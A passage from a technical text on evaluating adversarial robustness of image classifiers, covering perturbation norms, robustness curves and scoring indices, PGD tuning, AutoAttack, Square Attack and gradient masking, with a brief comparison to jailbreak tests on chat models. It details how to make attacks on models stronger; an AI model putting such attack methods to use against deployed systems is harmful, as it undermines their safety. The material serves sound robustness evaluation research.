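*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared people's perception of small changes with the whole family of pixel norms and several more elaborate measures, and found that none matched it. A tester therefore can't ensure that changes are invisible to people just by choosing a better norm.

Attacks under different norms also expose different weaknesses. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1* (2019) attacked ordinary models on four datasets under ℓ1 and ℓ∞. No adversarial example found under one norm fell within the limit set for the other. The results of Scionis and colleagues suggest the same for defended models. One CIFAR-10 model, trained against ℓ∞ changes, ranked first of 20 under ℓ∞ but 16th under ℓ2. Another, trained against ℓ1 changes, ranked first under ℓ1, third under ℓ2 and 16th under ℓ∞.

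If the concern is a physical cause, the tester can use it to choose the norm and ε. Slight errors in every pixel suggest ℓ∞ or ℓ2, and a few dead pixels suggest ℓ0. For a fixed camera, the tester could photograph a still scene many times and set ε from how much the pixel values vary. That ε is defensible for sensor noise, but it doesn't cover an attacker who can edit the file. Croce and colleagues accept that robustness to small changes in these norms is necessary but not sufficient.

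### Two curves that cross

Suppose two models face the same ten pictures, and the tester knows the size of the smallest harmful change for each, in brightness levels:

| Picture | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 17 | 20 | 26 |

Counting the distances above each limit gives the robustness curves:

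| Limit ε (levels) | 0 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 90% | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Model B | 80% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 30% |

Model A leads by 20 points at the standard perturbation limit of 8/255 but trails by 30 at 10/255. Someone who reports only the result at 8/255 will recommend model A, even though its accuracy falls sharply when the attacker can change each pixel value by two more levels.

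Training can produce a curve like A's. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) found that networks trained at one fixed ε became robust only to that value, and recommended varying ε at random during training. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier at ε = 0.3 and found that its accuracy dropped sharply just above that value. Testing such a model at its training limit therefore measures it at the most favorable point on its curve, just before the drop.

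Risse and colleagues found crossings among small published CIFAR-10 networks. The table shows their error rates converted to robust accuracy. Two of the methods use margin regularisation, which pushes the decision boundary away from the training images.

| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On PGD examples | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| On a provable bound on the loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
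| Margin regularisation plus PGD examples | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularisation for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Training on PGD examples ranks first at a perturbation limit of 1/255 and last at 8/255, so the ranking depends on the limit chosen. Testing at a few more limits doesn't fully remove this problem. Risse and colleagues proved that for any two finite lists with no limits in common, there is a data set and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every limit on the first list and the other is more robust at every limit on the second.

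*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis et al., July 2026) examines this on a larger scale, with 30 defended models and 1,000 pictures for each model and norm. As ε varied under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places.

Changes in rank make the results look somewhat less stable than they are. At the standard ℓ2 limit, five of the CIFAR-10 models had robust accuracies between 64.2% and 65.8%, so a shift of one or two percentage points, which could be chance with 1,000 pictures, is enough to move a model several places. But some reversals are large. At the standard ℓ2 limit, a model trained against ℓ∞ changes scored 71.1%, while one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes together scored 58.9%, yet the second model scored higher at larger limits.

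### Scoring the whole curve

Göpfert and Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed reporting the curve in place of a single point. A leaderboard needs one number per model, though, and Scionis and colleagues offer the Defense Optimality Index (DOI). Write d_f(x) for the smallest harmful change their attacks find for model f on picture x. They first build a "defense frontier", an imaginary model that has, for each picture, the largest distance that any model in the pool achieves. The index is the area under a model's robustness curve, divided by the area under the frontier's:

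$$\mathrm{DOI}(f)=\frac{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{def}}}\rho_f(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{def}}}\rho_{\mathrm{def}}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon},$$

where ε_def is the limit at which the frontier's robust accuracy reaches zero.

There is a simpler way to read this. Each picture adds 1/N to the curve until ε reaches its distance and nothing after that, so the area under the curve is just the average distance. Hence

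$$\mathrm{DOI}(f)=\frac{\sum_i d_f(x_i)}{\sum_i \max_g d_g(x_i)},$$

with g running over the models in the pool. In the example, A's distances add up to 83, B's to 100 and the frontier's to 119. The scores are 70% for A and 84% for B.

The scores depend on the pool. If a third model joins and raises the frontier's total to 150, A drops to 55% and B to 67%, though neither has changed. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this and publish a fixed reference pool. Adding a model can't change the order of A and B, because both scores have the same denominator.

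The range of ε is the more serious weakness, since it can reverse the order. Cutting off the integral at different limits gives these areas for the two models:

| Upper end of the range (levels) | 8 | 12 | 16 | No cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6.8 | 8.2 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Model B | 5.1 | 7.1 | 8.5 | 10.0 |

A wins if the range stops at 8 or 12 levels, but B wins if it extends to 16 or more. The DOI has no cut-off before the frontier reaches zero, so it includes robustness to changes that people would easily see or that would alter the class. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) gives reasons for the two upper limits it uses in a similar area score. Changes larger than 16 levels become visible, and beyond 30 the class is hard to recognise. With an area score, the tester doesn't have to pick one ε, but still has to decide how far the range should go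 and whether to weight every ε in it equally.

In the real case above, the model that led by 12 points at the standard ℓ2 limit has a DOI of 59.5%, while the other model has 60.4%. These nearly equal scores hide that one model is clearly better against small changes and the other against large ones.

Maho and colleagues instead use the half-distortion, the size of change that halves a model's accuracy. They report that an exponential decay fits their models' curves very well. It would fit a curve like A's badly, because that curve is flat at first and then falls steeply.

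### Reporting a distribution

Another option is to keep each picture's distance. Bosman and colleagues define the critical ε of a picture as the largest limit at which the model provably still classifies it correctly, and report how these values are distributed over many pictures. They object to robust accuracy at one ε because someone has to know an acceptable limit in advance, the figure doesn't show how much perturbation each picture tolerates, and two models with similar scores can fail by very different margins. Models A and B illustrate the last objection, since both have a median distance of 9 levels but B's distances are spread far more widely.

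A distribution of critical ε gives nearly the same information as a robustness curve, except that Bosman and colleagues leave out images the model misclassifies before any perturbation. They also use a verifier, which gives lower bounds on critical ε, whereas an attack gives upper bounds. A tester can read quantiles from the distribution, such as the perturbation size that 95% of the images withstand, and calculate confidence limits for them.

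For 11 of 12 small digit classifiers, the values were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms follow a bell curve. If that held generally, two numbers would describe a model's whole curve. The evidence is modest, since each distribution rests on at most 100 pictures and most of the adversarially trained networks in the study did not follow the pattern. The method is also slow, averaging about three and a half hours of processor time per picture on the digit classifiers. For some CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks, the verifier ran out of time too often to give dependable distributions.

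### The case for one fixed limit

A fixed ε still has advantages. Croce and colleagues had more than 120 evaluations on their leaderboard, and readers can compare them because every entry in a table was tested at the same limit. A fixed ε also saves computation, because an attack can stop as soon as it finds any failure within ε, and AutoAttack runs each later attack only on the pictures for which the earlier ones found no failure. The standard limit is also usually the one that the defence's designers trained for, so the test checks their claim.

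But a curve already contains the standard point, so a tester who publishes one loses no comparability. The objection that a curve takes too much computation has also weakened, because some attacks search directly for the smallest harmful change, and one such search per picture covers every ε. The least demanding set of attacks that Scionis and colleagues propose uses 4,000 queries per picture for a whole curve, while AutoAttack needed up to 7,566 for a single ℓ2 point. AutoAttack still does slightly better at the standard ℓ∞ limits.

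For most image classifiers, it makes sense to report the curve, mark the conventional ε on it and state which ε the application requires. If two models' curves cross, which model is better depends on the application.

### When the change has no norm

For text, a count of changed characters can't replace ε because it doesn't reliably measure how much the meaning changes. Drawing the forbidden word in keyboard characters changes many characters but keeps the meaning, while changing one letter turns "The transfer is not approved" into "The transfer is now approved", which means the opposite. If distances are measured between a language model's embeddings of texts, such as those in safeNLP, that model's mistakes affect which changes fall within the limit.

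Some written rules still provide a scale. Suppose a classifier sorts film reviews into good and bad, and the rule lets an attacker replace any word of a 20-word review with one of four listed synonyms. The maximum number of replaced words, k, then takes the place of ε. There are 80 ways to replace one word, 3,040 ways to replace two and 72,960 ways to replace three. As with ε, robust accuracy can only fall or stay the same as k grows, and the tester can plot it as a curve. For up to two replacements, the tester can run all 3,120 altered reviews, which amounts to a formal guarantee for that review if the classifier always gives the same answer to the same text. If all 20 words can change, there are about 95 trillion versions, and the tester has to search instead of running them all. The guarantee covers only the listed synonyms, and someone has to check that they fit the context. For example,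 "cold" can replace "cool" in a weather report but not in praise of a film.

An attacker making a forbidden request to a chat model doesn't need to keep the wording close to any original, and the rules on what the attacker may write often can't be ranked by size. One test may allow a string of 20 characters after the request, and another may allow role-play of any length but no meaningless strings. Neither test allows everything the other does, so one model can do better than another on the first test and worse on the second, with no scale between the tests on which to find where the ranking reverses. Testers can compare two chat models only under the same rules, and a success rate published without its rules is as hard to interpret as a robust accuracy without its ε.

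## Choosing the attack and its search budget

After choosing the norm and ε, a tester has to decide how to search the allowed region and for how long. A weak or short search makes the model look more robust than it is. For white-box tests of image classifiers, testers usually start with projected gradient descent (PGD).

### PGD, one step at a time

PGD needs a loss L, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. It starts at the original picture x, or at a random point within the limit, and repeats one update. For an ℓ∞ limit, the update that Mądry and colleagues used is

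$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t,y))\big).$$

The sign function keeps only whether the gradient ∇L is positive or negative for each value, so every value moves up or down by the same step size α. The projection Π then moves any value outside the allowed range to the nearest allowed value. Under ℓ2, the attack instead moves a distance α along the gradient, and the projection shortens any change longer than ε to length ε.

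Suppose one value in a picture has a brightness of 120 and can change by at most 8 levels, with a step size of 2. If the gradient stays positive, the value moves to 122, 124, 126 and 128. A fifth step would take it to 130, and the projection returns it to 128. The gradient may also change sign once the other values have moved, and the next step then lowers the value.

If forward and backward passes count as separate queries, the search budget for an image on which every run fails is twice the number of steps per run, multiplied by the number of runs.

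### What each setting does

The product of the step size and the number of steps limits how far the attack can move a value. Ten steps of 2 levels can move a value all the way across a 16-level range, while ten steps of 0.1 levels can move it by only one level.

The earlier network with two neurons shows how step size affects the result. At a limit of 1, its inputs run from −1 to 1, the classifier fails below −0.7, and the score peaks at −0.2. A run with steps of 0.25 finds the failure if it starts left of the peak, which a random start does 40% of the time. Ten steps of 0.01 cover a distance of only 0.1, so the run has to start below −0.6, which a random start does 20% of the time.

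Restarts repeat the search from new random points. The probability that five restarts all miss the failure is 0.6⁵ (about 8%) with the larger steps and 0.8⁵ (about 33%) with the smaller steps.

Too large a step can keep the attack from testing points inside the allowed region. Under ℓ∞, a step of 2ε moves every value with a nonzero gradient to one end of its range, so the attack only jumps between corners.

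In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) measured how parameter tuning and repetition affect PGD and several other attacks. Trying one parameter setting instead of eight reduced attack performance by about 4%. Also running the attack once instead of five times brought the total reduction to between 15% and 19%. This suggests that more of the search budget should go to restarts than to fine-tuning, though PGD was still much weaker when the step size was far too small.

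More restarts do not always help. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few images and found the final losses tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack that uses gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD. The conjecture was nearly right for their own CIFAR-10 model, since later attacks lowered its reported robust accuracy only from 47.04% to 44.04%. The conjecture failed for many other models, often because of the loss function.

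The standard loss is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the classifier gives to the right class. The classifier computes these probabilities from one score z_i per class:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose the right class scores 3 and two wrong classes score 1 and 0. The right class then has a probability of 84%, and PGD has a usable gradient. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the classifier's decisions unchanged, but it pushes the probabilities of the wrong classes below 10⁻⁸⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then zero, so PGD never moves from its starting point and the tester records the picture as robust.

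Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed a loss that avoids this, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. In the example, the DLR loss is −2/3 at both scales because the factor of 100 cancels. The loss becomes positive when a wrong class has the highest score.

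Under the fixed-step version of PGD that most often did best, average robust accuracy across 43 defended models was 54.84% with the cross-entropy loss and 50.47% with the DLR loss. Adjusting the step size automatically lowered the DLR figure to 48.53%, so on average the choice of loss function mattered more than the step size.

The last setting is whether to target a particular class. An untargeted run accepts any wrong answer and follows whichever direction raises the loss. A targeted run pushes towards one chosen wrong class, though the tester still counts any misclassification as a success. Croce and Hein compared nine targeted runs with five untargeted restarts, using the DLR loss. The targeted runs gave a lower robust accuracy for 35 of 36 models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The difference was usually a few points, but for one model robust accuracy fell from 48.41% to 35.93%.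 Some of the difference may come from the extra runs. On handwritten digits, the untargeted runs usually did slightly better.

A tester can often spot a bad setting from the attack's own records:

| Setting | Sign of a bad value |
|---|---|
| Loss function | The gradient is zero or close to it, and the picture barely changes |
| Step size too small | The loss is still rising steadily at the last step |
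| Step size too large | The loss jumps up and down, and its best value stops improving early |
| Too few steps | Doubling the steps breaks many more pictures |
| Too few restarts | Each new restart breaks pictures that the earlier ones missed |
| No targeted runs | A few targeted runs break pictures that survived the untargeted ones |

### How AutoAttack removes the tuning

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack because researchers kept reporting results from badly tuned attacks. Its core is Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its step size automatically. Auto-PGD starts with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed region, and measures progress at fixed checkpoints. In a 100-step run, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

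At each checkpoint, Auto-PGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss (at the first checkpoint, 16 or fewer of the 22 steps). It also halves the step size if the previous checkpoint left it unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it returns to the best point found so far. The search therefore starts broad and narrows around the best point. At a limit of 8/255, eight halvings would reduce the step from 16 brightness levels to a sixteenth of a level.

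Auto-PGD also uses momentum, which carries over part of the previous move. In its tests, it beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of the 43 models with the cross-entropy loss, and on 35 with the DLR loss. The exceptions were mostly models with misleading gradients, where a constant step of 2ε worked best.

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with both losses and adds two attacks of other kinds. FAB (fast adaptive boundary attack) looks for the smallest harmful change instead of the highest loss within a limit. Square Attack uses no gradients at all. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which introduced FAB, counts two forward passes and one backward pass per step, so the cost for a picture that survives everything is roughly as follows:

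| Part of AutoAttack | Search | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 1 untargeted run of 100 steps | 200 |
| Auto-PGD with DLR | 9 targeted runs of 100 steps | 1,800 |
| FAB | 9 targeted runs of 100 steps | 2,700 |
| Square Attack | 1 run | 5,000 |

A picture that withstands every attack takes about 9,700 queries in total, while one that the first attack breaks may need fewer than 200. AutoAttack therefore takes more computation on more robust models. The average of 7,566 queries per picture mentioned earlier came from a model with a robust accuracy of 77.1%, so the pictures that withstood every attack account for about 7,480 of it (77.1% of 9,700).

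Croce and Hein call AutoAttack "parameter-free", meaning that the tester has nothing to tune for each new model. The attack still has many parameters, but Croce and Hein chose their values in advance and used the same ones for every ordinary classifier. They fixed the first step size, the checkpoints, the 75% threshold, the nine targets, the 5,000 queries and the 100 steps, a number that Auto-PGD on its own leaves free. These values are not optimal for every model. For classifiers with random components, Croce and Hein changed the procedure by averaging 20 gradients per step, leaving out FAB and cutting Square Attack to 1,000 iterations.

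AutoAttack's fixed settings worked well on 49 models from published papers. It found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for all but one model, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13. For the exception, it came within 0.03 points of the published figure. That model's original test had used 180 restarts of 200 steps each, or 72,000 queries per image that withstood the attack.

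### Square Attack, a search without gradients

Square Attack needs only the model's scores. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed it as a random search that changes one square patch of the picture at a time. Each iteration, as *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) lays it out, has four steps:

1. Take the side length of the square from a schedule that shrinks it over the run.
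2. Choose a random position and a random change of colour, using the full perturbation limit.
3. Query the model with the altered picture.
4. Keep the change if it improves the loss, and discard it otherwise.

On a CIFAR-10 image, a 10 × 10 pixel square covers 300 of the 3,072 values. Square Attack starts with large squares, which change the scores a lot, and later uses small ones to make finer corrections. Each attempt takes one forward pass, so AutoAttack's limit of 5,000 queries allows about 5,000 attempts. On ImageNet, Square Attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than an earlier score-based ℓ∞ attack.

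Croce and Hein's results for each part of AutoAttack show what the gradient-free search adds. The table gives percentages for four CIFAR-10 models, tested at a limit of about 8/255, and for the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, tested at a limit of 0.3.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, model 1 | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
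| CIFAR-10, model 2 | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| CIFAR-10, model 3 | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, model 4 | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Digit classifier | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |

Model 1 is typical of networks trained on adversarial examples. After the targeted DLR runs, adding FAB and Square Attack lowers its result by at most 0.01 points. A tester who left those two out would need about four fifths fewer queries on every surviving picture. But leaving out Square Attack would be a serious mistake for model 4, because no other attack gets close to the final figure. Since the tester cannot tell beforehand which kind of model is under test, the extra computation is reasonable.

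Using Square Attack alone on model 1 overestimates robust accuracy by seven points. A tester with only black-box access should expect at least this large an error on a well-defended model, even with 5,000 queries per image. The earlier figure of under 1,000 queries for typical black-box attacks is a poor guide for testing such models.

### When ten steps are not enough

Croce and Hein observed that with a fixed step size the loss usually levels off after a few steps, and they warned against judging an attack by its number of steps. But they mostly tested models trained to resist attacks, and on ordinary models the number of steps can completely change the conclusion.

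Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, tested 42 standard image encoders, which are pretrained networks that turn a picture into a list of features. They left each encoder unchanged, trained a linear classifier on its features to recognise 100 ImageNet classes, and attacked it on the same 994 pictures. The short test used 10 PGD steps and the long one 200. Both used five restarts at each of two step sizes, ε/4 and ε/10, so each picture took about 200 queries in the short test and 4,000 in the long one.

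Survival in these tests is the share of initially correctly classified pictures for which the right class still outscores the class that was its closest rival at the start. ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer, had a survival of 60.1% in the short test and 8.4% in the long one. For DINO ViT-S/16, a smaller transformer trained on pictures without labels, survival fell by only 2.0 points between the two tests. Stopping at 10 steps would have greatly overstated survival for ViT-B/16 but only slightly for DINO ViT-S/16.

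The longer test raised the recorded attack time from 2.15 to 41.03 GPU-hours. (The paper's introduction presents these as totals for the 42 encoders, while an appendix gives them as the range of costs per encoder. A nineteenfold rise fits the first reading, since the number of steps rose twentyfold.)

The short test also yields a measure that Huang and colleagues call drift, which could help identify the encoders that need the long test. Each encoder's median drift had a rank correlation of +0.811 with its later drop, where +1 would mean that the two measures put the encoders in the same order and 0 that the orders are unrelated. Survival in the short test does not help, since its rank correlation with the drop was −0.006.

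Drift compares what PGD achieves with what a single step achieves. Four quantities go into the calculation for each picture:

- M, the margin, is the score of the right class minus the score of its closest rival on the original picture.
- L is the largest drop in the margin that the gradient at the original picture predicts within the limit. Under ℓ2 it equals ε times the length of the gradient.
- D₁ is the drop that one step of full size ε in that direction really produces.
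- D_k is the largest drop found by any of the k-step PGD runs or by the single step.

Dividing by L puts models with differently scaled scores on a common footing:

$$\lambda=\frac{M}{L},\qquad \kappa=\frac{L-D_1}{L},\qquad \rho_k=\frac{D_k-D_1}{L}.$$

Here λ is the slack the picture starts with, κ is the amount by which the single step falls short of the prediction, and ρ is the drift. The margin that remains after the attack is M − D_k. Divided by L, it is

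$$m=\lambda+\kappa-1-\rho_k,$$

and the picture survives if m is positive.

Take a picture with a margin of 3, a gradient of length 8 and an ε of 0.25. The gradient predicts a drop of 8 × 0.25 = 2, so λ is 1.5. Suppose the single step lowers the margin by only 1.2 and ten steps of PGD lower it by 2.6. Then κ is 0.4, ρ is 0.7 and

$$m=1.5+0.4-1-0.7=0.2.$$

The picture passes the test. But if 200 steps lower the margin by 3.2, the drift rises to 1.0, m falls to −0.1 and the picture fails.

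A second picture can end the short test with the same m of 0.2 but be in much less danger. Suppose its margin is 2.4, the prediction is again 2, and the drops are 1.9 after the single step and 2.0 after ten steps. Then λ is 1.2, while κ and ρ are both 0.05. The longer attack gained almost nothing over the single step, so following the original gradient had already produced nearly all of the drop that PGD could find. For the first picture, the attack more than doubled the drop by leaving the original direction, and more steps may increase it further.

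Huang and colleagues found this pattern on five encoders when they ran a 500-step attack on the pictures that had survived the 200-step test. The longer attack broke 79 of the 283 pictures with high κ and high ρ, and none of the 478 with low values of both.

The relation also shows in the encoder medians, though not perfectly:

| Encoder | Median drift after 10 steps | Loss of survival from 10 to 200 steps |
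|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-S/16 | 0.16 | 2.0 points |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.18 | 3.4 points |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.49 | 17.6 points |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.57 | 30.5 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.68 | 51.7 points |
| Swin-B | 0.94 | 45.4 points |

Of the 42 encoders, 17 lost at least 20 points. If a tester could run the long test on only 11 encoders, choosing those with the most drift would find 11 of the 17. Choosing those with the highest survival would find five, about as many as choosing at random. The correlation was +0.882 on 11 further encoders and +0.819 under an ℓ∞ limit, so it does not seem to depend on one set of models or one norm. Its size is uncertain because there are only 42 encoders and many are closely related. A 95% interval that accounts for these relationships runs from 0.42 to 0.95.

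These results come from small perturbation limits. The ℓ2 limit of 0.25 is a twelfth of the 3.0 that Scionis and colleagues use for defended ImageNet models, and the ℓ∞ limit of 0.375/255 is about a tenth of the usual 4/255. Huang and colleagues do not present the 42 encoders as defended models, and they chose such small limits because most of these encoders would fail at larger ones, leaving no differences to study. They also tested four defended encoders, and survival did not fall for any of them between 10 and 200 steps. This is weak evidence that short tests suffice for defended models, because the limits were far below what the defended encoders could withstand.

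Drift is best used to decide where to use more computation. It indicates whether running PGD for more steps is likely to find adversarial examples for more pictures, but low drift cannot rule out a failure that PGD would miss however many steps it runs.

### Spending less on hard pictures

Another way to save computation is to divide it unequally among the pictures. AutoAttack spends most of its queries on pictures it never breaks. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that instead gives up early on pictures that look hard to break.

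The attack ranks the pictures by loss at each restart and drops those with the lowest values. The share dropped starts at zero, rises by ten percentage points per restart to 90%, and ends at 97%. The remaining pictures get more steps, rising from 25 per restart to 50. The attack also records which starting directions succeeded in the first round and favours similar ones later.

On each of 47 defended models, the adaptive attack gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack, by 0.1 percentage points on average, with about a tenth of the forward passes and a fifth of the backward passes. For the most robust CIFAR-10 model, the robust accuracy was 65.88% when measured with AutoAttack, which used about 6,400 queries per picture, and 65.78% with the adaptive attack, which used about 670.

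The saving depends on how well the loss predicts which pictures are hard to attack. On four models whose original papers had greatly overstated their robustness, the saving in forward passes shrank to a factor of 1.4 to 2.7. Discarding pictures also makes the results less informative about individual pictures, because the attack may stop on a picture after a few dozen steps and count it as robust. This is acceptable when the tester wants one overall percentage but not when a particular input matters.

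### Dividing queries among attacks

*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), which also proposed the Defense Optimality Index, sets a number of queries per picture and then determines how to divide them among attacks. Scionis and colleagues count forward and backward passes equally and offer sets of attacks for 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. Every attack in these sets looks for the smallest change to the picture that causes an error.

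They first ran a pool of seven such attacks on 17 defended models, with restarts and targeted runs, for up to 1,000 queries per run. The smallest change that any attack in the pool found for each picture defines the "attack frontier", the lowest robustness curve the pool can produce. They then scored each attack a by how close its curve comes to the frontier:

$$\mathrm{AOI}(a)=\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min}-A_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min}-A_*}.$$

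AOI stands for Attack Optimality Index. A_a is the area under the attack's curve, A_* is the area under the frontier, ρ(0) is ordinary accuracy, and ε_min is the limit at which the frontier reaches zero. Both areas are measured up to ε_min. An attack that matches the frontier everywhere scores 100%.

Suppose a classifier gets five pictures right, and the smallest harmful changes the pool of attacks finds for them are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 brightness levels. The area under the frontier is the average of these, 6, and ε_min is 10. If one attack finds changes of 2, 5, 6, 9 and 10 levels, its area is 6.4 and its AOI is (10 − 6.4)/(10 − 6), or 90%. At a limit of 4.5 levels, however, the robust accuracy is 80% under this attack and 60% on the frontier, so an attack with a high AOI can still greatly overestimate robust accuracy at a particular ε.

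To build a set of attacks, a greedy algorithm starts with no queries assigned. It repeatedly buys whichever extension of a run gains the most AOI per additional query, and stops when the queries run out or nothing improves the score. Two of the resulting divisions look like this, with restarts and targeted runs included:

| Norm | Attack | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
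| ℓ∞ | Auto-PGD with DLR | 2,400 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| ℓ∞ | Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 800 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| ℓ∞ | FMN | 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| ℓ∞ | PDPGD | 0 | 0 | 3,500 |
| ℓ2 | PDGD | 1,400 | 4,300 | 6,100 |
| ℓ2 | Auto-PGD with DLR | 1,100 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| ℓ2 | Alma | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| ℓ2 | Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 500 | 900 | 1,100 |

This version of Auto-PGD shrinks its limit after each success and widens it after each failure. FMN, PDPGD, PDGD and Alma are other gradient-based searches for small changes. Under ℓ∞, almost all the queries beyond the first 4,000 go to restarts and new attacks. Targeted runs receive only 100 of the 12,000 queries under ℓ∞, compared with 4,700 under ℓ2, so a division of queries that works well for one norm may work poorly for another.

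Scionis and colleagues compared these sets with AutoAttack on 13 models they had not used in the construction. AutoAttack returns a single point, so they ran it at ten limits and joined the points with straight lines, which makes its AOI approximate. The table shows the results with 12,000 queries.

| Norm | Models with an AOI at least as high as AutoAttack's | Models with a robust accuracy at least as low at the usual ε | Average robust accuracy relative to AutoAttack |
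|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The advantage is clearest under ℓ2. On one ImageNet model, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new set. More queries help least under ℓ∞, the norm for which researchers have refined their attacks most. Increasing the budget from 4,000 to 12,000 queries raised the average AOI by 0.28 points under ℓ∞, 0.73 under ℓ2 and 1.12 under ℓ1.

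A fixed number of queries makes the amount of computation predictable, but not always smaller. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack averaged from 192 queries per image on a model with no robustness to 6,691 on the most robust model. A tester who only wants to confirm that a model fails at one ε will usually finish sooner with AutoAttack.

The set that takes the least compute can serve as a first screen. Scionis and colleagues suggest comparing a new model's curve after 4,000 queries with an established model's curve after 12,000. If the new model's curve is lower everywhere, they reject the new model, since further queries can only lower its curve. A model rejected this way would also lose the full 12,000-query comparison, but this doesn't prove that the established model is more robust, because a better attack might lower that model's curve further.

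The index has the same weakness, since it measures distance from the best results in the pool and not from the true smallest changes. If every attack in the pool misses the same adversarial examples, the frontier misses them too, so a set of attacks can score 100% and still greatly overstate a model's robustness. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this and note that their pool contains only gradient-based attacks. The error could be large. On CIFAR-10 model 4 in the AutoAttack results, the three gradient-based attacks left robust accuracy at 32.34% or higher, while Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowered it to 20.44%.

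## Checking that the attack did not simply fail

An attack that fails because it is badly set up gives the same result as one that fails because the model is robust. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give a clear example. They re-tested Ensemble Diversity, a CIFAR-10 defence that trains several networks to differ in how they score the wrong classes. Its creators had used ten steps of PGD, each a tenth of ε, and reported a robust accuracy of 48% at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues kept the model and ε the same and changed only the search, one change after another:

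| Change to the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per picture | 7% |
| A different kind of attack on the survivors | 5% |
| Repeats of that attack | 0% |

The original ten steps could move a value by at most ε, only half the width of its allowed range.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues call the gap between measured and true robustness "obscurity" in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018). This gap was 48 percentage points for the Ensemble Diversity defence. True robustness is usually unknown, and a stronger attack shows only that the gap was at least as large as the resulting drop in measured robustness.

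Running an attack for too few steps is easy to correct, but gradient masking is harder because it makes the model's gradients useless to the attack, and more steps may not help. Gradient masking has several causes, each of which needs its own remedy.

### Functions with no useful gradient

Suppose a defence rounds each input value to the nearest tenth, hoping to wipe out small changes. Take a model with a single input value x and the score

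$$s(x)=0.9-2\,g(x),\qquad g(x)=\tfrac{1}{10}\,\mathrm{round}(10x),$$

which is right when the score is above zero. At x = 0.42 the rounded value is 0.4 and the score is 0.1. A limit of 0.04 lets the attacker reach 0.46, which rounds to 0.5 and gives a score of −0.1, an error. But g is flat except at its jumps, so the gradient at 0.42 is zero and PGD never moves.

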